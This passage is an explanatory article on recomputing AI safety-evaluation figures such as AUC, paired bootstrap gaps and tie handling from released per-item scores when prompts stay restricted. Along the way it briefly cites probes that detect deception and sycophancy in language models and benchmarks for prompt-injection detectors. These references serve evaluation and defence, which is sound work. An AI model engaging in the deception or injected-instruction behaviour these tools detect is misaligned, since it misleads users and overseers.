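# Reproducing AI safety-evaluation results without releasing restricted data

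## What it means to recompute a safety result without the data

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does something harmful, or whether a safeguard around the system works. Researchers give the system a set of prompts or tasks, score each response, and publish a few numbers that summarise the scores. Other researchers would normally check these numbers by running the test again, but in safety work they often cannot, because the team that built the test may not share its prompts. The team can still make a narrower check possible by publishing the score for every prompt without the prompt's text, along with a short program that calculates the headline numbers from those scores. Anyone can run that program on an ordinary laptop.

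Suppose a team has two detectors, A and B, that rate how likely each request to a chatbot is to be harmful. The team reports that A separates harmful requests from benign ones better than B. It is not allowed to publish the requests because some are for help with weapons and others come from a dataset whose licence forbids copying. The steps the team took to get from the requests to its claim determine how much of that claim an outsider can still check.

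### From the requests to the printed claim

Each request is an item, or one unit of the evaluation. In other evaluations, an item may be a question or a whole task. The team puts every item in the format a detector expects, runs the detector and saves its output. The format alone can change a result substantially. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model Mistral-7B answered 50.1% of a set of science questions correctly in one common prompt style and 72.4% of the same questions in another.

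Every item also has a label that records the answer taken as correct, which here is either "harmful" or "benign." People assign some labels and models assign others, and both can make mistakes.

The team derives a per-item score from the output, meaning the number or verdict recorded for one item and one system. If the detector is a small classifier, its output is already a number and little is left to do. If it is a language model that writes its judgement in prose, the team needs a rule to turn the prose into a score, and the choice of rule can change the score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, saved one model's answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems and marked the identical text with three plausible rules for finding the final answer. Taking the last number in the text gave an accuracy of 90.37%. Accepting only a number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule,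 which sometimes picked up a figure from the middle of the working, gave 54.59%.

The team then summarizes the scores in a single metric. For a detector, this is often the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a team can compare detectors that use different scales.

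A different sample of requests would have produced a somewhat different AUC, so the team reports an interval as well, commonly using the bootstrap. It draws items at random from its own test set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size. It computes the AUC of that set, repeats the procedure thousands of times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. To compare A with B, the team scores both on the same redrawn items each time and records the difference, which gives an interval for the gap between them. The further that interval lies from zero, the stronger the support for the published claim that A beats B.

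Safety papers routinely report such figures. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (deferring to a user's mistaken belief). Their main measure is AUROC with a bootstrap 95% interval. On deception dialogues unlike the training data, the best probe reached 0.722, with an interval from 0.69 to 0.76, and the runner-up reached 0.696, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.73. The two intervals overlap, and the results table gives no interval for the difference, so the printed figures do not show how firm the ranking is, though anyone with the per-item scores could work it out. The intervals were also narrower on larger test sets. One probe's interval ran from 0.70 to 0.93 on 54 dialogues,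 while the intervals on 2,984 conversations were only about 0.03 wide. The language model GPT-4o labelled those 2,984 conversations, and the bootstrap does not account for any labelling mistakes it made.

### Where a check can start

An outsider can enter this chain at different points, and everything upstream of the entry point stays as the team left it.

| Check | What the outsider needs | Stages it repeats | What it accepts as given |
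|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the model | Requests, labels, both detectors, scoring rule | Outputs, scores, metric, interval | The choice of requests and their labels |
| Rescore saved outputs | Outputs, labels, scoring rule | Scores, metric, interval | Also the outputs |
| Recompute from saved scores | Labels, per-item scores | Metric, interval | Also the scoring |

Rerunning the evaluation is the most thorough check and the most demanding. Biderman and colleagues point out that many headline results cannot be rerun because the developer never made the model available. Even when a rerun is possible, a disagreement can be hard to interpret. In *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (2026), researchers re-evaluated a published edit to a language model's weights with the original prompts, sampling settings and grader. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 3.5 percentage points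 above the published figure. With the original version of the software that runs the model, the difference was still 2.6 points, mostly in three of the original evaluation's ten jobs, and the researchers could not explain it.

Some variation of this kind is normal because graphics processors do not reproduce sampled text exactly. Switching off random sampling does not fully eliminate the variation. With random sampling off, Verma replaced one component with another that implements the same mathematical operation, and the generated text changed on 39 to 55% of prompts, depending on the model family.

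Rescoring grades saved outputs without running the model under test again. In the weight-repair study, the researchers' grader reproduced the recorded grade on all 400 published sample outputs, so a change in grading probably did not cause the rerun's different result. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has a command for rescoring, and UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains how to apply the original scorer, or a different one, to a saved log. In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) built a checker for simulated trades between AI buyers and sellers. Where a language model played the seller, their replay also starts from the text the model produced, and they do not claim that a second call would produce the same words.

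Rescoring can expose a faulty scorer. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a study of how models judge computer code, mentions an earlier scorer that could define a test without running it, and so recorded false passes. An outsider could discover this fault from the generated programs, but not from the list of passes alone. However, outputs may be as sensitive as prompts. A model's full answer to a question about a pathogen is itself hazardous. Rescoring may also require a judge model, a second language model that grades the first, which brings back some of the instability of a rerun.

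The last entry point is the per-item scores. Model-free recomputation derives the reported figures from these scores without running the evaluated model or a judge. Inspect also supports this. Its logs hold each item's input, output, target and score alongside the aggregate results, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. A function documented in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* recalculates the aggregates after someone corrects a score.

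Recomputing statistics from released results takes far less computation than regenerating those results. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity and is not a safety study, comes with a bundle of results from which anyone can recompute every reported statistic in minutes on an ordinary processor. Regenerating the bundle requires the trained models and a graphics processor, and retraining takes ten hours or more per model. The researchers did not release the models from four of their training runs, so outsiders can check the results for those four only by using the bundle or retraining the models.

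### The score receipt and its verifier

For the two detectors, a minimal release could look like this invented file:

```
# requests file, SHA-256: 3c9e51...   detectors: A v1.2, B v0.9
# metric: AUC   interval: bootstrap over items, 10,000 draws, seed 7
item,label,score_A,score_B
r001,harmful,0.91,0.62
r002,harmful,0.74,0.80
r003,benign,0.33,0.71
r004,benign,0.12,0.20
r005,benign,0.79,0.66
```

A file like this is a score receipt, a released record of item identifiers, labels, scores, settings and file hashes from which an outsider can recompute a reported figure. The program that recomputes it is an arithmetic verifier. It pairs each harmful request with each benign one, which makes six pairs here, and finds that A puts five of them in the right order and B four. It compares the resulting AUCs with those in the paper, then repeats the bootstrap from the recorded seed, the number that fixes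 the sequence of random draws. If any figure does not match, it stops with an error. Five items would give too wide an interval to be useful, so real receipts need hundreds or thousands of rows, but the procedure is the same.

The two comment lines at the top of the receipt matter because they record the settings needed to reproduce the numbers. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) reports AUROCs with intervals from 10,000 bootstrap draws, each of which samples whole groups of related steps. *AERIC* (2026), on detecting implicit harm in dialogue, samples single rows instead. The tool-error study also leaves 311 of its 4,147 records out of the comparison between detectors because some of the signals have no value for them. Someone who sampled single steps, or treated those 311 records differently, would get other numbers from the same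 scores and, if the receipt omitted the settings, could wrongly conclude that the result had failed to reproduce.

The string after "SHA-256" is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file or text that changes if the content changes. *Data-NoMAD* (2025), which presents a tool for certifying survey data, uses the example "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." The SHA-256 hash of that sentence has 64 characters and begins ef537f25. Without the full stop, the hash begins d7a8fbb3. It is not feasible to recover the text from its hash, but someone who guesses the text can hash the guess and compare. Because the team printed the hash of its private requests file, an auditor who later gets access can hash the file and check whether it has changed.

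Some published research already comes with a verifier. *StrictPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade reasoning step by step, includes a script that checks ten input files against their recorded hashes and recomputes the paired statistics. The script needs no model weights, graphics processor or network connection. The analysis scripts behind *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* also run without a model, but the release omits the sample-level scores, so outsiders receive the summary tables but cannot recompute them.

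### Why the text is missing

The sample file has no column for the requests. Releases often leave out such text because of a licence. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model will read. The release replaces the restricted text in 664 rows with SHA-256 fingerprints, which anyone with a licensed copy of the source dataset can use to restore the text.

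Other material is hazardous. *Hashmarks* (2023) deals with dual-use research, which could serve harmful ends as well as good ones. It proposes that experts publish their questions with only hashes of the correct answers, so that people can test what they already know without learning anything new.

A test set may also have to stay hidden because a model that has seen the questions in advance can produce skewed results. Google DeepMind (2026) gave this reason when it announced that it would test a Gemini model on confidential benchmarks with outside partners, including the Singapore AI Safety Institute.

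### An unsettled word

"Score receipt" is not yet a standard term, and recent papers with "receipt" in the title tend to use the word differently. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes several projects in which a receipt is a cryptographically signed record of something an AI agent did. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), such a record contains the name of the tool the agent called, hashes of the input and output, a timestamp and a signature. These help establish that the call happened and that nobody altered the entry later. But the record contains no labels or per-item scores, so an arithmetic verifier cannot use it. Zhu and Chang examined twelve kinds of claim about their simulated market and concluded that a generic signed receipt does not determine the value of any of them. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) uses "receipt" to mean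 something closer to a citation, a trace from a statement in a model's answer to the document that supports it.

An outsider with a score receipt can check whether the released labels and scores produce the printed AUC, whether the gap between two detectors and its interval are right, and whether the number of items matches the paper. A verifier relies on evidence that Zhu and Chang call sufficient for a claim, meaning that it leaves only one possible value for that claim. The outsider cannot use the verifier to check whether the named detectors produced the scores, whether the labels are correct, or whether the requests are a good test of harm. The outsider also cannot check coverage, which is whether the released records include every run the team planned, unless the team fixed the list of runs beforehand. These questions lie beyond the trust boundary, the point past which a reader must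 take the evaluator's word. *StrictPRMBench* describes its own boundary by stating that a successful run of its script is "not a certification of every historical study procedure".

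## What per-item scores determine: AUC, ties and bootstrap gaps

An arithmetic verifier begins with the AUC, because the gap between two detectors and the interval around that gap both follow from it. A detector wins a pair when the harmful item has the higher score. With P harmful items and N benign ones there are P × N pairs, and

```
AUC = (wins + ties/2) / (P × N)
```

Eight invented items are enough to follow the arithmetic by hand.

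| Item | Label | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | harmful | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| h2 | harmful | 0.80 | 0.7 |
| h3 | harmful | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| h4 | harmful | 0.412 | 0.2 |
| b1 | benign | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| b2 | benign | 0.408 | 0.5 |
| b3 | benign | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| b4 | benign | 0.10 | 0.1 |

Detector A scores h1 and h2 above all four benign items, and h3 and h4 below b1 but above the other three. That makes 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14 correctly ordered pairs out of 16, an AUC of 0.875. Detector B also scores h1 and h2 above all four benign items. It scores h3 below b1, level with b2 and above the other two, which contributes 2.5 because a tie counts as half. It scores h4 above only b4, which contributes 1. The total is 11.5 out of 16, an AUC of 0.71875. The AUC gap between the detectors is 0.15625.

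### Only the order counts

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the team could replace them with ranks. With A's eight scores ranked from lowest to highest, the harmful items have ranks 4, 5, 7 and 8, which add up to 24. If the four harmful items had the lowest scores, their ranks would add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. The difference, 14, is the number of wins. Tied items share the average of the ranks they occupy, so B's harmful items have ranks 2, 4.5, 7 and 8, and 21.5 − 10 gives 11.5 again.

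A team that would rather not publish raw scores can therefore publish ranks and still let outsiders check the AUC. The bootstrap also works on ranks, because resampled items keep their order. But outsiders can't tell from ranks how many requests scored above 0.5, or whether a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of harm.

It also has to be clear which label high scores indicate. A common Python function for computing AUC, scikit-learn's *roc_auc_score*, needs only labels and scores, and it takes the label that comes later in numerical or alphabetical order as the positive class, the one high scores should indicate. This is correct for "benign" and "harmful", but if the team renamed its benign items "safe", then "safe" would become the positive class and the function would return 0.125 for detector A. The function can also weight items, or return a standardised area for only the part of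 the curve with few false alarms. If a receipt gives the metric only as "AUC", an outsider has to guess which options the team used.

### AUC and the point of use

Anyone who uses a detector has to decide how many requests to act on, and the AUC is only loosely related to performance at that point. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, work out the exact relation. They study language models that grade their own answers to mathematics problems, in a setting where a person can review only a fixed share of the answers. Call the share of positives that the reviewer catches the recall. For n items, of which a share p is positive, they prove that

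```
average recall over all review budgets = p/2 + (1 − p) × AUC + 1/(2n)
```

where the budgets run from one item to all n. Detector A fits the formula. Someone who goes down its list from the highest score has found 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 4 of the four harmful requests after each step, an average recall of 0.75. The right-hand side is 0.25 + 0.4375 + 0.0625, which is also 0.75.

AUC is an average that gives every budget equal weight, including those nobody would choose, so a detector with a lower AUC can still be the better one to use. For one model on a set of school mathematics problems, Gulati and Wunder compared the model's own confidence in its answers (AUC 0.873) with a probe of its internal activations (AUC 0.858). The probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors when the reviewer could check 5% of the answers. In a safety example from Bajwa and Poesio, the probe with the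 best AUC on their high-stakes conversations (0.774) caught 5.1% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, while a probe with an AUC of 0.755 caught 7.3%.

An outsider could discover either reversal from per-item scores, but not from a printed AUC. With the scores and labels, anyone can compute recall at any budget, including budgets the paper doesn't report.

### Rounding and ties

Suppose the team rounds A's scores in its file to two decimal places. Items h4 (0.412) and b2 (0.408) both become 0.41, which turns a win into a tie. A's AUC falls to 13.5/16 = 0.84375, and the gap between the detectors shrinks from 0.15625 to 0.125. The verifier would report a mismatch even though the paper's figure was right.

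In a large test set, one new tie hardly changes the AUC, but rounding can create many ties, particularly when a model scores most items close to 0 or 1. The extreme case is a file with only yes-or-no verdicts. If A's scores become 1 above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, nine pairs are wins, six are ties and one is a loss, so the AUC drops to 12/16 = 0.75. That is a valid AUC for the verdicts, but a reader cannot use it to confirm the 0.875 calculated from the scores.

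Rounding in computer arithmetic can also create or break ties. In the usual 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, which is greater than 0.3. A score that is the average or sum of several outputs may therefore tie with another score on one machine and exceed it on a different machine. The safe course is to save the scores that the original analysis used to 17 significant digits, which is enough to restore them exactly, and to have the verifier start from those.

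Because tied pairs get half credit, the AUC does not depend on how the software sorts equal scores. Other metrics can. Suppose a reviewer can check four requests from detector B's list. The top three are h1, h2 and b1, and h3 and b2 tie at 0.5 for fourth place. The reviewer catches three harmful requests if h3 comes first in the file, but only two if b2 does. Gulati and Wunder avoid this by reporting the average over random choices among the tied items, which is 2.5 here, and they compute it by formula instead of by sampling. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) computes an error rate over progressively larger shares of a model's most confident answers without correcting for ties, so the result can depend on the order of the rows if ties occur.

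### Rates at a fixed threshold

Many safety results are rates, such as the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks. To recompute one, an outsider needs the labels and either the verdicts or the raw scores and the threshold, including a rule for scores equal to the threshold. If detector B flags scores of 0.5 or higher, it catches three of the four harmful items and raises false alarms on two of the four benign ones. If it flags only scores above 0.5, it catches two harmful items and raises one false alarm.

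A shared threshold may not make sense for two detectors. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC partly because only one of their two probe types produces scores centred on zero. They also report the share of positives caught at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the data determine the cut-off. They omit this figure for test sets with fewer than 100 negatives, because a single false alarm would already exceed 1%.

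For a single rate, Gulati and Wunder use the Wilson confidence interval instead of the simpler Wald interval, which is unreliable for small counts. One of their test sets contains only 80 errors. To compare two systems, Verma recommends counting the items both got right, both got wrong, only the first got right, and only the second got right. If only the totals were compared, ten gains and ten losses would look like no change. These four counts require a file that matches the two systems' results item by item.

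### One paired draw by hand

The gap between A and B has the same requirement, and one bootstrap draw shows why. The draw takes four harmful items at random, with repeats allowed, then four benign items the same way. It might produce h1, h1, h3, h4 and b1, b2, b2, b4.

Under A, each copy of h1 beats all four benign items. Items h3 and h4 each lose to b1 and beat the rest. That gives 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14 out of 16. Under B, each copy of h1 again beats all four. Item h3 loses to b1, ties with both copies of b2 and beats b4. Item h4 beats only b4. That gives 4 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 11 out of 16. The gap for this draw is 3/16, or 0.1875.

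Only 65,536 draws of this kind are possible from the eight items, so we can compute their spread exactly. The standard deviation is 0.136 for A's AUC, 0.190 for B's AUC and 0.142 for the gap. If the two AUCs varied independently, the gap's standard deviation would be 0.234. The actual figure is much smaller because both detectors do well on h1 and h2 and worse on h4. A draw with extra copies of h4 lowers both AUCs, and much of the change cancels in the difference.

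Suppose the team releases the same scores but lists B's harmful scores in reverse order, so that 0.2 sits beside h1 and 0.8 beside h4. B's AUC is still 0.71875 and the gap is still 0.15625, so a check of the headline figures passes. But the draw above now gives B 10 out of 16 instead of 11, so the gap for that draw is 0.25. Over all possible draws, the standard deviation of the gap rises from 0.142 to 0.249, which makes the interval much too wide. A receipt therefore needs identifiers that both systems share.

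This is also why separate intervals for A and B cannot replace an interval on the gap, since they don't show how far the same items are hard for both detectors. Gulati and Wunder's rule is "never a difference of two marginal intervals", where a marginal interval is one for a single detector. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026), a study of detecting lung disease from voice recordings, gives the same advice and notes that differencing the separate intervals would substantially overstate the uncertainty. The size of the overstatement depends on the correlation between the two AUCs. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a proposed framework for detecting risks in AI systems, assumes a correlation of about 0.80 for the two models it would compare. At that correlation, if both AUCs are equally uncertain, the correct interval is about 45% as wide as one that treats them as independent.

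The systems may not even share labels. Phalod compares three confidence scores for multiple-choice answers, and each label records whether the chosen answer was correct. Two of the scores refer to the same chosen answer. The third has its own method for choosing an answer, so it can refer to a different one, which may be right when the other is wrong. A receipt for comparing all three scores would therefore need two label columns.

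The bootstrap also holds the scores fixed. Gulati and Wunder train their probes once and resample only the test items. They report separately that retraining from different random starting points gives AUROCs with standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.014. One set of per-item scores is not enough to estimate this variation from retraining.

### Items that belong together

The bootstrap draw worked by hand treated h1 and h2 as unrelated, but a test set may contain five rewordings of one dangerous request, or ten messages from one conversation. If a detector misses one rewording, it will probably miss the others, so five rewordings provide less information than five separate requests. Drawing whole groups, such as all the rewordings of a request or all the messages in a conversation, accounts for this.

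Medical studies have the same problem when they include several recordings of one person. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* resamples its 67 participants rather than their recordings, because resampling recordings would make the intervals too narrow. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) resamples its 53 groups of cases, called runners, and then resamples cases within each one. Repeated answers to one prompt also form a group. Zhu and Chang average the repeated runs for each simulated buyer before comparing conditions, so that extra runs don't count as extra buyers.

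Even slight similarity within groups can matter when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines comparisons between language models on an exam of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. It uses a standard correction, the design effect, which gives the factor by which grouping increases the number of items needed:

```
design effect = 1 + (average group size − 1) × intraclass correlation
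```

The intraclass correlation measures how much more alike results are within a subject than across subjects. With about 859 questions per subject, a correlation of only 0.001 gives a design effect of 1.86, so the exam would need nearly twice as many questions to tell two models apart with the same confidence. Correcting for subjects changed which adjacent models in the top ten could be distinguished. The corrected result was not very stable either. When the researchers resampled the 14 subjects, five of the nine comparisons were unresolved in 44.9% of draws and six in 55.0%.

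Ignoring groups can make a bootstrap interval too wide as well as too narrow. In Bajwa and Poesio's larger deception set, each of 371 scenarios supplies one honest answer and one deceptive one. A scenario that raises a probe's score on both answers has little effect on their order. Resampling the answers separately breaks up the pairs, so this shared effect no longer cancels and the interval may be too wide. For this set, it is better to resample scenarios and include both answers each time, which also keeps the numbers of honest and deceptive answers equal. To compare two probes this way, an outsider would need both probes' scores for all 742 answers and a column identifying the scenario.

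When groups overlap, the receipt also needs a rule for items that belong to more than one, because an outsider could hardly guess it from the scores. *Automated Perceptually-Motivated Assessment of Photographic Consistency in Paired Clinical Photographs* (2026) draws whole source publications, but some of its photograph pairs span two of them. Such a pair enters the sample once if both publications are drawn, and it does not enter again if one of them is drawn twice.

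### The rest of the recipe

Someone with the right scores, identifiers and groups can still get a slightly different interval if they use different settings. The original team can prevent this by recording its settings, which takes only a few lines.

The seed fixes the random draws only in combination with particular software. Many analysis scripts generate random numbers with the Python library NumPy. Its *Compatibility Policy* guarantees the same stream of numbers when the generator, seed, sequence of calls, library build, environment and machine are all the same. The default generator may change in a later release, and drawing five numbers one at a time may give different values from drawing five at once. *NEP 19* (Kern, 2018) describes the stricter rule that NumPy had followed for the previous decade, which required every version to produce exactly the same numbers. NumPy still includes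 an older generator with stronger guarantees across versions, but its output can also differ between machines.

Row order also matters because the random number generator picks rows by position. If someone sorts the file by label, row 5 holds a different request, and the same seed gives a different bootstrap interval. Phalod saves the shuffled question order to disk for reruns.

A team can avoid both problems by publishing the row numbers that each draw selected. For 10,000 draws from a set of 742 items, that is 7.42 million numbers, or about 15 megabytes at two bytes each. The study of clinical photographs releases its bootstrap output and seed. A team could also use an interval that needs no random numbers, such as the DeLong interval, which *Toward AI epidemiology* plans to use as a check on its paired bootstrap.

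Bootstrap draws can also differ in how they treat the two classes. The draw by hand was stratified, meaning that it took a fixed number of harmful items and a fixed number of benign ones. Gulati and Wunder also stratify for their AUROC comparisons, with 2,000 draws. Phalod uses 2,000 draws too but lets the class sizes vary, so a draw can contain only one class. The AUC is then undefined because there are no harmful-benign pairs to compare. With eight items split evenly, this happens on average once in 128 draws, or about 16 times in 2,000.

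Phalod discards such draws, but software differs in how it handles them. Since *Version 1.6* (2024), scikit-learn's AUC function has returned "not a number" with a warning when only one class is present. An ordinary percentile calculation over the list then also returns "not a number" unless the script removes those entries. In the chemistry library scikit-fingerprints, *skfp.metrics.auroc_score* lets the user choose between an error, "not a number" and a fixed value such as 0.5. Using 0.5 for both detectors would add a gap of exactly zero to the list for each such draw.

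The percentile also needs a definition, because NumPy offers nine standard methods and four variants for computing it. With 2,000 draws, the default method puts the 2.5th percentile almost exactly at the 51st smallest gap, while another standard method uses the 50th. These two values are usually very close, so the choice rarely matters unless the interval ends near zero.

Missing scores can change the result far more. Suppose detector B crashed on h4 and has no score for it. If the team leaves h4 out for both detectors, A has an AUC of 11/12, B has 10.5/12, and the gap is about 0.042. If the team uses every score each detector has, both AUCs are 0.875 and the gap is zero. If the team counts the crash as a failure to detect and gives B the lowest possible score on h4, the gap is 0.21875. All three rules are defensible, so readers can be sure which one the team used only if it is written down.

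Zhu and Chang's design puts most of these choices in an "analysis contract", which is part of a signed plan for the experiment. The contract records the pairing, grouping, estimator, seed, number of draws, input order and interval convention. Phalod's description of the gap test is fuller than most, giving the number of draws, the seed, the percentiles and the rule for one-class draws. But it omits the random generator and the percentile method, so rerunning the saved script is a safer check than writing a new program from the paper.

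### Exact fractions and tolerances

Two correct programs can print different last digits, so a verifier needs a rule for what counts as a match. For the AUC itself, the rule can be exact equality. Without ties, the AUC is a whole number divided by the number of pairs, P × N, as *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth* (2017) notes. With half credit for ties, it is a whole number divided by 2 × P × N. Detector A's AUC is 28/32 and detector B's is 23/32, so the gap is 5/32. A program that counts in whole numbers gets these exact fractions on any computer if it starts from the same saved scores.

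Published figures, however, are rounded, and rounding conventions differ. To four places, the gap of 0.15625 becomes 0.1563 if halves are rounded up, but Python rounds an exact half to the nearest even digit and prints 0.1562. A verifier that compares printed text would reject one of these, so it should check whether the exact value falls within the range that could round to the published figure.

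That range can span many pairs. Bajwa and Poesio's set of 742 answers has 371 × 371 = 137,641 pairs, and the smallest possible change in its AUROC is about 0.0000036. An AUROC printed as 0.706 is therefore consistent with about 275 different totals, so a few altered scores could easily go undetected. If the team stores the exact count in its receipt, the verifier can detect much smaller changes.

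Tolerances can hide differences in definition as well as in arithmetic. Gulati and Wunder checked one of their formulas against 42 stored results and found agreement to floating-point precision. They had used the share of answers the reviewer actually checked, which differs slightly from the nominal 5% because the reviewer can check only whole answers. Using the nominal share would have produced discrepancies of up to 0.000016, too small to detect with a tolerance of 0.0001.

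Bootstrap intervals cannot always be reproduced to the last digit. This is usually harmless, but it matters when the lower end of the interval is so close to zero that a rounding error decides whether A beats B. Zhu and Chang store each mean as a sum and a count, so the means are exact. For the ends of an interval, they store a margin of numerical precision, and if the decision threshold lies inside that margin, their verifier returns no verdict.

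### When a record is enough

How can a team know that its receipt contains enough fields? Zhu and Chang give a formal condition. Take any two runs that could have occurred. If both would leave the same released record, then the claim must have the same true value in both:

```
for all runs r1, r2:   record(r1) = record(r2)  ⇒  claim(r1) = claim(r2)
```

A record that meets the condition is sufficient for that claim. We can prove that a record is not sufficient by finding two runs with identical records but different true values for the claim.

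The labels and one detector's full scores determine its AUC, because they fix the number of wins and ties. Item names are not needed. Ranks alone do not determine a rate at a fixed threshold. Halving all of A's scores would leave the ranks and the AUC unchanged, but the share of harmful items above 0.5 would fall from 75% to zero. Two columns of scores that are not matched by item do not determine the interval around a gap. In the reversed list above, the columns hold the same numbers, but the spread of the gap is different.

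A record containing only the line "AUC = 0.875" is insufficient for every claim here, including the AUC, because a team could have printed that line after a run with a different true value. Zhu and Chang therefore forbid a verifier to rely on a reported figure when the underlying evidence is missing. They also define sufficiency by what the evidence determines, not by how a program behaves. Otherwise an empty file would count as sufficient as long as the verifier never gave an answer.

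The condition applies to one claim at a time, so Zhu and Chang use a grid of 13 groups of fields and 12 claims about their simulated market to mark which fields are necessary for each claim. Here is the same kind of grid for the two detectors.

| Released field | AUC of one detector | Rate at a fixed threshold | Gap between two AUCs, with bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label for each item, and which class is positive | Needed | Needed | Needed |
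| Scores | Full scores, or ranks that keep ties | Full scores, or verdicts | Full scores or ranks, for both detectors |
| Item identifiers shared by both detectors | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Threshold, and the rule for scores equal to it | Not needed | Needed, unless the file has verdicts | Not needed |
| Credit for ties; any weights or partial range | Needed | Weights only | Needed |
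| Rule for missing scores | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Group of each item | Not needed | Not needed | Needed if items are related |
| Seed, generator, library version and row order | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, unless the file lists the drawn rows |
| Number of draws, stratification, rule for one-class draws | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, unless the file lists the drawn rows and all are usable |
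| Percentile rule | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

An ordinary results file will often cover the first two columns, but even a reasonable-looking record tends to omit something from the last. Verma advises teams to record their exclusion rules, tolerances and method of calculating uncertainty, and prints a sample run record with hashes for the item list and the file of per-item scores. The sample's entry for uncertainty is "bootstrap_1000". This gives the number of draws, and the record includes a seed elsewhere, but it doesn't specify the unit to draw or the percentile rule, so two careful people could compute different intervals from the same scores.

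## What published score packages contain and what their checks found

In 2026 several research teams published the records behind their scores and reported what they found when they recomputed their own results. Most of these cases come from general AI evaluation, with models that grade mathematics, sort texts, screen job applicants, read prescriptions or value companies. Only one concerns a safety property. The same recomputation works for safety metrics because the arithmetic does not depend on the subject. For example, an AUC is calculated from pairs of items in the same way whether the positive items are requests for weapons or questions whose right answer is missing from the options.

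### Recounting from item-level records

*StrictPRMBench* gives the most detailed account of a recount, and its script runs without a model. The study covers process reward models, which score each step of a written solution to a mathematics problem. To choose the best of 32 solutions, a program combines each solution's step scores into one number, for instance by multiplying them or taking their geometric mean. Multiplying favours short solutions, because every score below 1 lowers the product. In a simplified example, a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 has a product of 0.45, and deleting the third step raises it to 0.65. The geometric mean rises only from 0.82 to 0.87. The study counts how often a deletion changes which solution is chosen.

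The script reads nine data tables and an audit record. For each of 4,622 combinations of a reward model and a problem, the main table lists the winning solution under each rule before and after the deletion. The script first confirms that no combination appears twice and that every recorded change of winner matches the listed winners. It then finds that multiplication changes the winner more often in all 14 pairings of a reward model with a problem set, by 9.6 percentage points on average.

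A further analysis compares deleting steps that the argument needs with deleting redundant ones. A recount from 5,600 records reproduced the published estimates exactly but showed that the published intervals were too narrow. The original script had resampled pairs of deletions as if they were unrelated, although the 400 deletions on one problem set came from only 164 problems. When the researcher resampled whole problems, the intervals became 1.3 to 1.9 times as wide, but the conclusions still held. The researcher could make this correction only because the records identify the problem each deletion came from.

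Other claims failed the checks. An earlier version had reported a result for a larger reward model on 600 questions from two problem sets, but the archive held only 143 usable records, all from one set, so the researcher withdrew the claim. Three experts' completed forms were byte-for-byte identical, so the researcher stopped treating them as independent opinions. Some of the original repository's reproduction scripts only printed stored tables, so they would succeed even if the tables were wrong.

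The release still lacks the step scores of the shortened solutions in the main test. This is a large gap, because an outsider can recount the recorded winners but cannot find out which solution a new combining rule would pick. The researcher is also plain about the limits of the hash checks: "Checksums establish file identity, not scientific validity."

*Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) describes a package with far more records. The paper tests models that choose a label from a list and should answer "none" when the right label is missing. The release contains the requests, the models' recorded answers, the metrics and the scoring code. A program rebuilds the input texts from fixed versions of public datasets and checks them against their hashes, so even the field order and line endings must match. Validation rejects duplicates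 and incomplete sets of answers, and the researchers checked the identifiers of all 224,964 model responses. One model gave 1,369 unusable answers in the main test, which remain in the records and count in the denominators.

Anyone can use the recorded answers to recompute the scores without calling a model. The researchers tested the package's scoring code and saved bootstrap results with an isolated recomputation. In a separate check, they reconciled the point estimates, the single figures that the intervals surround.

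They also measured the effect of rounding. One model, Jev, reports its probabilities to only two decimal places. The researchers rounded the more precise scores of another model, Laya, in the same way and recomputed its AUROCs. In the worst case, the AUROC fell from 0.7823 to 0.7134. That drop is more than twice the gap between the two best deception probes in Bajwa and Poesio's study, so this kind of rounding could easily reverse a ranking. The affected score was the entropy of the model's probabilities over 13 options, which is high when the probability is spread evenly. Ties are a likely cause. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, rounding can turn the rest into zero, and many different answers then share an entropy of exactly zero.

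Recorded answers also do not show how much a model's output varies between calls. Jev runs on its developer's servers, so the researchers could not inspect how it processes requests. In a check on eight questions, its choices stayed the same across repeated calls, but some scores changed by up to 0.02. The researchers do not treat such a small check as proof that the model is deterministic.

### When a model did the grading

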